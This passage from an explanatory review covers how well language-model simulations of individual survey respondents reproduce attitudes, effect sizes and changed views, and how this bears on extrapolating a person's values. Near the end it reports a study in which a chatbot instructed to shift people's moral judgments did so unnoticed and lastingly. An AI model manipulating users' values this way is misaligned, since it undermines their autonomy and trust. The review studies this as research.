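share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k.

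If four questions each have a correlation of 0.1 with the others, the best single score accounts for 32.5% of the variation in answers. If the correlation rises to 0.5, that share rises to 62.5%, and the four questions are much closer to measuring one thing. Among the Stanford participants, the best single score accounted for 14% of the variation. It accounted for 43% in the demographic simulations, where opinions had partly collapsed onto one dimension.

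With many questions, the share in the formula comes close to r, which helps explain why the first two measures have such similar values in the Stanford data. They partly measure the same distortion, so the improvements in them are not independent evidence.

The third measure is ideological sorting, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their self-described ideology. Among the participants it was 0.26, which means that ideology accounts for about 7% of the variation in a typical attitude (0.26²). In the demographic simulations it was 0.57, or about a third of the variation, and with combined data it was 0.38, or about 14%. Demographic simulations are especially prone to exaggerating sorting because ideology and party are two of the five facts in the prompt. A researcher using them would find far too few conservatives like Marian who oppose the death penalty.

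*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared answers from 28 language models with those of the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. Park and colleagues cite this work for the finding that language models make attitudes too strongly correlated and spread them over too few dimensions. The personas had only demographic traits, so they represented types of people rather than specific individuals. The result agrees with the Stanford demographic simulations but does not show how detailed personal data would change it.

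### Why accurate guesses can produce a distorted sample

Simulations that are accurate individually can still form an inaccurate sample, as an invented town shows. Half its residents are conservative and half are liberal. On school prayer, 70% of each group takes its own side's position, and the same is true of gun permits. Within each group, people's answers to the two questions are unrelated.

A simulation based only on people's ideology is most accurate when it gives every conservative two conservative answers and every liberal two liberal ones. It is then right 70% of the time and also gets the totals right on both questions.

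| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative answers to each question | 50% | 50% |
| People with one conservative and one liberal answer | 42% | 0% |
| Correlation of each answer with ideology | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Every guess was as good as possible, yet the simulation has no residents with mixed views, who make up 42% of the real town. This happened because the simulation turned each 70% probability into a definite answer. In a town of only conservatives, the same rule would also get the totals wrong, because every simulated resident would take the conservative side when only 70% of the real residents do.

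One could instead draw each answer at random, so that a conservative gets the conservative answer 70% of the time. In this town, that would restore both the totals and the correlations, but it would lower accuracy to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), as random guessing did for the simulated voters earlier. In a real population, separate random draws could make answers too weakly correlated, since people's views are connected in ways that the simulation does not capture.

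A simulation that gives a probability for each answer would ease this conflict between accuracy and realistic spread, but a pollster would still need to know how the answers are correlated.

More information about each person also reduces the distortion. If Marian's record makes one answer 95% likely, choosing that answer removes much less variation than choosing one that is only 70% likely. If every answer were certain and correct, there would be no distortion. This is one reason to expect interviews and survey answers to improve results for the whole sample as well as individual predictions.

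### How much personal data and training help

Across all eight measures, including hyper-rationality, simulations built from both interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and participants. Simulations built from interviews alone closed 42%, and those built from survey answers alone closed 40%. None of the distortions disappeared. The median gives little weight to hyper-rationality, which was slightly worse with the combined data. The mean of the eight figures is about 48%.

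Fine-tuning helped further. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model closed a median of 69.3% of the gap when it had the interviews and survey answers, even though they had not trained it directly to reduce the distortions. The same kind of training with only demographic information closed 28%, so most of the improvement depended on detailed data about each person.

This is of limited use to someone hoping to avoid running a survey. Each round of training uses answers from roughly 840 participants, and those answers would already give good estimates of the sample's averages, spread and correlations.

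A lower distortion score can also result from noise. Completely random answers, for example, would have almost no correlation with ideology, but they would not represent anybody's politics. Persona simulations had the weakest correlations between questions and the least collapse onto one dimension, but they were the least accurate for individuals. Park and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to random errors.

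The results also depend on the model. GPT-4o showed little variance compression when Park and colleagues gave it only demographics, unlike Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-4o's answers vary more between runs, which may have increased the spread without reflecting any more knowledge of the participants. Combined data also closed less of the gap in average answers and in the distance between distributions with GPT-4o. The 53.5% figure therefore applies to only one model and one set of questions.

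Park and colleagues did not include the distortion measures in their original preregistration. Several of them have since founded or acquired shares in companies that simulate human behaviour. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before those companies existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Both facts are reasons to want an independent team to repeat the comparison, though they don't make the results wrong.

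### Randomized experiments

Social scientists often care more about what changes people's answers than about what people think. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different versions of a situation and compare the results. Park and colleagues had participants and their simulations take part in five published experiments. The experiments tested, for example, whether people judge harm to be worse when it seems intentional and whether power makes people less trusting.

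They measured each effect with Cohen's d:

d = difference between the groups' averages ÷ standard deviation within the groups.

If two groups rate a harmful act at 5.0 and 4.6 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2, Cohen's d is 0.2. Among the participants, effect sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.90.

The simulations overstated these effects. The median ratio of simulated to real effects was 8.2 for demographic simulations, 5.8 for persona simulations, 5.5 for survey simulations and 5.2 for interview simulations. Combined simulations did best but still overstated effects by a factor of 4.9. The estimate that they closed 46% of the gap is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 27% to 73%.

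Variance compression causes some of the inflation, because d is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If simulated answers have only 70% of the real spread, d will be about 1.4 times its true value even when the difference between the averages is correct. Inflation of 8.2 therefore requires much stronger compression than on the GSS, exaggerated differences between the groups, or both. Park and colleagues attribute part of the improvement with combined data to a more realistic spread.

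Despite this inflation, larger simulated effects generally went with larger real ones. For combined simulations, the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92 across the five studies, but with so few studies, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. Persona, survey and interview simulations had similar correlations, between 0.91 and 0.94, so a paragraph about each person was enough to predict the relative sizes of the effects about equally well. General knowledge of how people react may explain this, or the published results may have been in the model's training text.

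The study with the smallest effect helps test that second possibility. The original paper's title states that dehumanization "increases instrumental violence", but the Stanford participants showed almost no effect (d = 0.04, not statistically significant). Demographic and persona simulations showed significant positive effects (0.23 and 0.16), and survey simulations showed a significant negative one (−0.16). Interview and combined simulations, like the participants, showed no significant effect. This is encouraging for interviews, but it is a single study.

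The inflated effects would mislead researchers who use simulations to plan an experiment. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If the true d is 0.2, that means 400 people per group. If a simulation overstates the effect by a factor of 4.9, the researchers would calculate that they need only 17.

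## From predicting answers to extrapolating values

When a simulation predicts that Marian will say "too little" is spent on schools, researchers can check the prediction against her questionnaire. Value extrapolation concerns answers no questionnaire contains, such as what she would want if she thought about it for longer or learned more. A simulation that predicts her present answers might be a good starting point, or it might only reproduce answers she would later take back.

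### Decisions and volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

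Besides knowing more, Yudkowsky's conditions for extrapolation include thinking faster and being "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

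Some extrapolations are riskier than others, and Yudkowsky describes the differences with three rough quantities. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and he would find the most distant ones incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

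The proposal was for a superintelligent AI that would extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend should extrapolate much less, only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. An assistant acting for Marian is in much the same position as Fred's friend.

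Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, similarly distinguishes preferences from volitions. Someone may prefer to watch a cat video while wishing they preferred a mathematics video. Hoang calls working out a person's volition "volition learning" and describes it as mostly a prediction problem, since it means predicting what an alternative version of that person would prefer. If so, more accurate simulations would be direct progress towards extrapolating people's values.

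### Objections to the target

Some critics doubt that there is one definite thing to predict. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues object that conditions such as "full information" depend on value judgments from outside the person's preferences. Marian could learn about test scores, teachers' pay, or what happens to small towns that lose their school, and each might shift her opinion in a different direction, so somebody has to decide which facts count and when she has heard enough.

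Yudkowsky's partial answer is to leave that decision to the person and count only the desires they would want counted. This helps when Marian has clear views about what should influence her, but learning could change those views too, so the same problem arises again.

Learning may replace someone's values instead of clarifying them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If enough education turned the hunter into the scientist, it is unclear why the scientist's wishes should count as what the hunter really wanted. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, avoids this problem because it does not assume that flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint.

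Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to extrapolating the values of a whole society. They reject the idea that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding and that everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. In their view, societies work because they have ways to settle conflicts between people who continue to want different things, and a search for a common goal may end with one group imposing its values on others. This is a serious objection to the plan for humanity, but a much weaker one to working out what Marian would want from her own assistant.

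Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that even coherent, widely shared preferences can ruin a society, so AI developers should not aim to satisfy them. They would make competence the goal instead and require AI systems to be accurate, honest and lawful whatever people prefer. But they defend these requirements partly on the grounds that people aspire to them when they reflect on the AI they would want, so reflective preferences are still part of their justification.

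These objections are strongest for long-distance extrapolation. They hardly affect the case of Fred's boxes, where Fred lacks only one fact and would accept the correction immediately.

### Current, considered and informed answers

Predicting Marian's volition involves more than predicting her next questionnaire, and it helps to separate three kinds of answer.

| Answer | What happens before she gives it | Example |
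|---|---|---|
| Current | Nothing | She rates a plan to merge her school district with its neighbour |
| Considered | She thinks carefully, without new information | She writes down the best reasons on each side, then rates it again |
| Informed | She learns relevant facts and decides whether they change her mind | She finds out how other mergers went, then rates it again |

Nearly every study of individual simulations tests how well they predict people's current answers. This includes the retests, in which participants answer again two weeks later without being asked to think harder, and tests on new topics. For example, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines whether digital twins can predict Brazilians' preferences on policy proposals they have not evaluated. Such tests cover value extrapolation in the mildest sense, predicting a judgment that someone has not yet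 made, but not predicting what the person would want under better conditions.

One of the 19 studies in the Columbia mega-study came closer to eliciting considered answers. Participants and 1,001 digital twins each stated an attitude, considered the opposite point of view, and stated the attitude again. Because developers train language models to follow instructions, Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether the twins would give up their attitudes more readily than people. Predicting which participants would change their minds is a separate task.

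Deliberative polls provide some of the best evidence of how people answer once they are informed. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what a cross-section of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains. Participants answer a survey, deliberate, and answer again. They know more afterwards, and their average opinions often change substantially. Researchers have mostly used these real before-and-after answers to study groups rather than individuals.

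Other work on changing views has different targets. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses demographics and Big Five scores to simulate whether and how 341 people revise their beliefs after seeing what others believe. Someone in that situation can change their mind after learning only that they are in the minority. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies whole societies, using texts from the 13th to the 21st century. One of its benchmarks rewards a model for having values close to those of later centuries. This treats later values as better, whether or not people in the earlier century would have accepted them.

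### What a person's own account adds

The best reason for optimism is that people's accounts of themselves help predict judgments they never stated. The Stanford interviews helped predict people's answers to survey questions even when the interviews neither contained nor clearly implied those answers.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo et al., 2025) tested whether this extends to changed views. Its 54 participants discussed healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing rules with a chatbot that kept asking for their reasons. In one task, models had to predict a participant's current view, such as whether more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. In the other, they had to predict how the participant would respond to a new condition, such as how they would rate the cameras from 1 to 10 if the operators kept footage for only two days and checked it only after problems. A prediction counted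 as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

| Source of the prediction | Current views | Changed views |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview and survey answers | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on another subject | 58.6% | 44.6% |
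| Best system tested | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person's own retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The personal material helped GPT-4o. When the researchers substituted another participant's answers on the same subject, accuracy on changed views fell to 39.3%, no better than with demographics alone. Part of the benefit may come from knowing someone's original view, since a person who strongly supports cameras will usually still support them after a small change in the rules.

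Changed views were harder to predict than current ones. The best systems closed about 62% of the gap between the score for guessing the most common answer and the retest score for current views, but only 38% for changed views. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different scoring rules and only 13 people provided usable retests.

A person's answers about one of the three topics did little to help predict their views on another. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic instead of carrying a person's way of reasoning from one topic to the next. Longer transcripts made almost no difference to predictions of changed views.

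Much of the models' error was in predicting whether a view would change at all, and they predicted no change too often. In healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but it correctly predicted the direction of change 89% of the time.

Even this is not quite a test of informed answers, because the participants imagined a new condition and reported how they thought it would affect them. They didn't learn that the condition was true, live with it, or find out later whether they had predicted their own reaction correctly.

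### Copying people's mistakes

Researchers score simulations against the answers people gave, including answers they gave by mistake. Suppose Marian would stand by eight of her ten answers after careful thought but change the other two. A simulation that reproduces all ten answers would score 100%, while one that gives her considered answers would score 80%. Comparing the score with how consistently she answers the same questions on a retest does not solve this, because a mistake she makes both times looks like a settled view.

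Exact-match scoring favours a simulation that always gives Marian's usual answer and so leaves out her occasional slips. In that respect, an accurate simulation may be closer to her settled view than her answers on any single questionnaire.

The scoring rewards copying predictable mistakes. If Marian wrongly believes that her district spends half as much as it does, a simulation of her scores best when its answers reflect that belief. Defenders can reply that this is necessary, because nobody can correct a mistake in a simulation that does not represent it. To extrapolate Fred's choice, a simulation would have to represent his wish for a diamond and his false belief about the boxes, and then change only the belief.

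But a simulation's score on Fred's current answers can't show whether it represents why he wants box A or only that he says "box A". To find out, researchers have to supply the missing fact and see whether the simulation switches to box B, as it should if it represents his reason. Simulations may fail this test, since the models in HugAgent often failed to predict whether a new condition would matter to someone.

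### Gaps that the model fills by itself

When a record contains no evidence of how a person would judge a question, the model's default largely determines the answer. The Stanford participants seldom revealed their views on moral questions in their interviews, so values extrapolated from those interviews could be mostly ones the model acquired in training, presented as the participants' own.

The nearest test of this for moral judgment is the set of everyday dilemmas that Su and colleagues gave their participants. A full interview raised GPT-5's accuracy on these by less than one point. Su and colleagues also examined the 31 errors where the transcript contained relevant evidence but GPT-5 drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5 tended to predict that participants would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation. The participants had actually been pragmatic, withdrawn from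 the situation, or accepted that they could not meet them all. An assistant with that bias would commit Marian to more duties than she would take on herself.

Thirty-one errors are too few to establish a general bias, and another language model classified them. There is better evidence that the interview didn't help. According to Su and colleagues, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), which had language models ask people about their preferences, had also found no significant gain in the moral domain.

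Doctors and relatives face the same kind of gap when a patient can no longer make decisions. The usual standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A perfect predictor would answer the factual question but would not establish the moral claim.

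Relatives rarely predict a patient's preferences with more than 68% accuracy, according to research cited by *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the history of a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor, which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Like a demographic simulation, it would estimate a patient's preference from those of similar people, using a survey of many people about hypothetical medical situations.

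Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed using language models to base the prediction on the individual patient instead. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the patient's writings contain real evidence of what they would want, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, with more of its context. If the writings contain no such evidence, Marchegiani argues, the predictor will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want.

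The dilemma is slightly too simple, because evidence comes in degrees. The Stanford results suggest that a model can combine many weak hints that no relative would think to look for. However, those hints helped predict survey attitudes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that treatment decisions often have no medically best option and depend on how the patient would weigh risks against benefits. These decisions are closer to Su and colleagues' dilemmas, where the interviews did not help.

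No one appears to have tested a personalized predictor on patients' treatment choices. Even a good test would have a basic limitation, because a patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot confirm the prediction. Researchers would have to ask people who still have that capacity about illnesses they can only imagine, so they would again be checking predictions against current answers.

The best general reply to the problem of gaps is that a simulation doesn't have to fill them. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to ask its programmers, suspend itself or shut down when someone's volition was too unpredictable or contradictory. It would give the distant wishes it could still extrapolate more weight as warnings than as reasons to act. Marian's assistant could likewise hold back a donation on weak evidence that she would regret it, but require much stronger evidence before giving her money away.

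This reply works only if the simulation's confidence is trustworthy. Li and colleagues found that for two of their three subjects, longer transcripts made models more confident in wrong predictions of changed views. Better questions might reduce the gaps. Su and colleagues suggest asking people about past situations that involved the same trade-off as the decision in question. Their four fixed follow-up questions were a step in that direction but did not improve accuracy.

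### Stated values and paid choices

Marian might tell an interviewer that generosity matters to her and then keep $4 of the $5 in the dictator game. Even a model that predicted both perfectly would not show which one an assistant should use to extrapolate her values.

Hoang suggests that what people say when asked may reflect their volitions better than preferences inferred from their behaviour. Kazeev and Phan describe how people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but tend to reward agreement and flattery when they rate its answers. Most of them would presumably stand by what they said rather than their ratings, which fits Hoang's suggestion.

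Marian may instead have praised generosity to please the interviewer and kept the money because her heating bill was due, and she might defend that choice however long she reflected on it. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. Edelman and colleagues note that someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same whether they do so from ambition or under pressure from others.

A reasonable reply is to look at what people want to want, as Yudkowsky does with Fred's hatred of Steve. Interviews may suit this better than questionnaires or games, because people explain their choices and sometimes say which ones they regret. Where the evidence still conflicts, an assistant that predicts both the statement and the choice can recognize the conflict and ask the person about it. It could tell Marian that she usually says yes to such requests but gives less than she says she would like to, and let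 her decide.

No known study has asked people to compare their survey answers with choices they made for real money and say which they stand by, then tested whether a simulation could predict their verdict. Such a study would not be expensive, because the Stanford researchers already have both kinds of data from the same participants.

### Simulations that know too much

A language model's training text contains far more about school finance than Marian will ever read. If her simulation uses that information, its answer may resemble the one she would give if she were better informed. But the model may change her preferences as well as her information. In the economic games, simulations chose the most profitable options too often, and interviews did not correct this. A simulation of Fred extrapolates his wish if it uses the diamond's location to pick the right box, but it replaces his wish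 if it picks the other box because the cash inside is worth more.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested how simulated people respond to new information. They used America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters received balanced briefings on five policy areas and took part in structured deliberation. The researchers gave five language models each voter's party, age, income and ten other demographic facts, and asked the same questions with and without the briefings. Five of the questions measured hostility towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 10.

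| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The real voters became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, DeepSeek's barely changed, and the other three models' became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters. GPT-5.1 did better on the 47 policy questions, though its simulated voters' answers shifted in the opposite direction from real people's on 12 of them.

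Wali and Tayyab attribute the errors to stereotypes of how partisans react to policy arguments. In another experiment, they replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 in both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, which is more than three times the change in the real voters. Some of the apparent learning may therefore also be a reaction to having any extra text in the prompt.

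These were demographic simulations built with models that are no longer the newest, and the results are group averages. The comparison is also imperfect because the voters talked to each other as well as reading. A simulation built from a full interview might do better. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons between people who learned something and simulations of them, and none of the five models reproduced the change.

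The best reply is to extrapolate only a little, adding one fact at a time. If Marian agreed to support the booster club because she thought the money would go to the school band, and it will actually pay for a golf outing, her assistant can tell her so and ask whether she still wants to give. It doesn't have to simulate a wiser version of her.

### Asking people whether they agree

That reply makes the person's own endorsement the final test. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) is the nearest published attempt to let people judge their own simulations. In this experiment, 88 online workers answered questions that their digital twins had already answered with more than 75% confidence. Each worker saw the twin's answer only after giving their own, and then rated the system's accuracy, usability and trustworthiness. The experiment used that threshold so that twins could answer enough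 questions to be useful without losing much accuracy, which also makes it a practical example of a simulation that sometimes declines to answer.

The workers judged whether a twin could reproduce their current answers. Nobody asked them whether a twin's answer was better than their own when the two differed, which is what matters for extrapolation. We have found no study that asks this.

Work on group decisions uses a different standard, under which a representative need not say what the person would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, require only that the group's decision be equally good for that person:

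loss = expected benefit when the person takes part − expected benefit when the representative does.

The full definition uses the largest such discrepancy across the decision procedures considered. A representative could use entirely different words from Marian and still have zero loss, as long as the differences do not affect what she gets from the outcome.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this with data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, these people had written opinions on political questions, and a language model had drafted a consensus statement. Each person then criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained models on the criticisms of 1,828 participants and used those models to write criticisms on behalf of the other 462. One participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. Given that participant's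 original opinion and the draft, the larger trained model raised the same concern.

Replacing everyone's criticisms with those of the trained representatives caused little or no loss, while untrained representatives did significantly worse. However, people had written their own opinions, so the representatives handled only the last step. The consensus model also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, and a separate model, rather than the participants, estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be stronger evidence, and they do not propose replacing people in real decisions.

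Endorsement can mislead too, because asking for it may change what people think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The effects were large, with a Cohen's d between 0.7 and 1.6, and grew to between 1.0 and 2.1 over the next two weeks. Discussions with a control chatbot had no such effect. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

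Even a neutral conversation may influence people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed personal dilemmas with a language model that was instructed not to recommend an action or promote any value. Their priorities still shifted temporarily towards values centred on themselves. If Marian agrees with her simulation after talking to it, she may have recognized her own view, or the conversation may have given her a new one.

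### A direct test

Researchers could test extrapolation by predicting how people would answer if they were informed, then giving them the information. Suppose several counties are considering merging small school districts like Marian's. Few residents know much about the subject, and the facts could reasonably change their minds.

1. Researchers interview 1,200 residents and ask them to rate the merger from 0 to 10.
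2. Simulations built from the interviews and first ratings predict how each person would rate it later under three conditions. The researchers store these predictions where no participant can see them.
3. The researchers randomly divide the participants into three groups of 400. One group does nothing. Another spends an hour writing down the best reasons on each side. The third reads balanced briefings and questions experts who disagree.
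4. A month later, everyone rates the merger again.

The group that does nothing shows how much ratings change by themselves. People who give an extreme rating at first often give a more moderate one the next time, whether or not they have learned anything. The writing group gives considered answers, and the briefing group gives informed ones.

The researchers should score predictions for each person separately, because averages can hide most of the change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that deliberation can reorder participants in ways that the usual measures of polarization miss. Here are invented ratings from four people in the briefing group, with predictions from two simulation methods.

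| | Before | After | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Luis | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Dana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Owen | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Both methods get the average exactly right. A simple measure of how well they predict individuals is

skill = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the simulation ÷ sum of squared errors of a simple forecast).

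If the simple forecast is that nobody changes their mind, its squared errors add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 14. Method A's add up to 2, so its skill is 0.86. Method B's add up to 38, so its skill is −1.7, meaning it does much worse than predicting no change. In the real experiment, the simple forecast should also allow for the average change and the drift towards moderate ratings, both estimated from other participants.

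Individual changes are hard to measure because each one combines the noise in two ratings. If both ratings have the same spread and the same reliability R, and correlate at r with each other, then

reliability of the change = (R − r) ÷ (1 − r).

With R = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the result is only 0.33. Even a perfect prediction of people's real changes would correlate with the measured changes at 0.58, the square root of 0.33. The researchers should therefore ask several questions about the merger and average the answers. With about 200 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and measured changes.

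The briefings need to be checked for persuasion. Two teams could write them independently, and each version could go to half of the 400 people, with no chatbot involved. If the two halves give clearly different average ratings, the informed answer depends on who wrote the briefing. Yudkowsky's term for this is "spread", and a simulation should not then report a single answer as what Marian would want.

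Finally, each participant would see three ratings, each with a short reason, and choose the one they stand by without knowing which was which. The three would be their own latest rating, the simulation's prediction for them, and a prediction for somebody else. If participants chose the prediction for somebody else as often as the one for them, their approval would be evidence only that the reasons sounded good.

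This last step could separate extrapolation from ordinary prediction. Suppose the simulation predicts that Marian will move to 6, but she stays at 3. She then sees the reasons and decides that 6 is what she really thinks. The forecast was wrong, but it may have been a successful short-distance extrapolation. She should rate the merger again a few weeks later to check whether the change lasts. This kind of experiment can't test what she would want after ten years on the school board, because nobody could yet confirm the answer.
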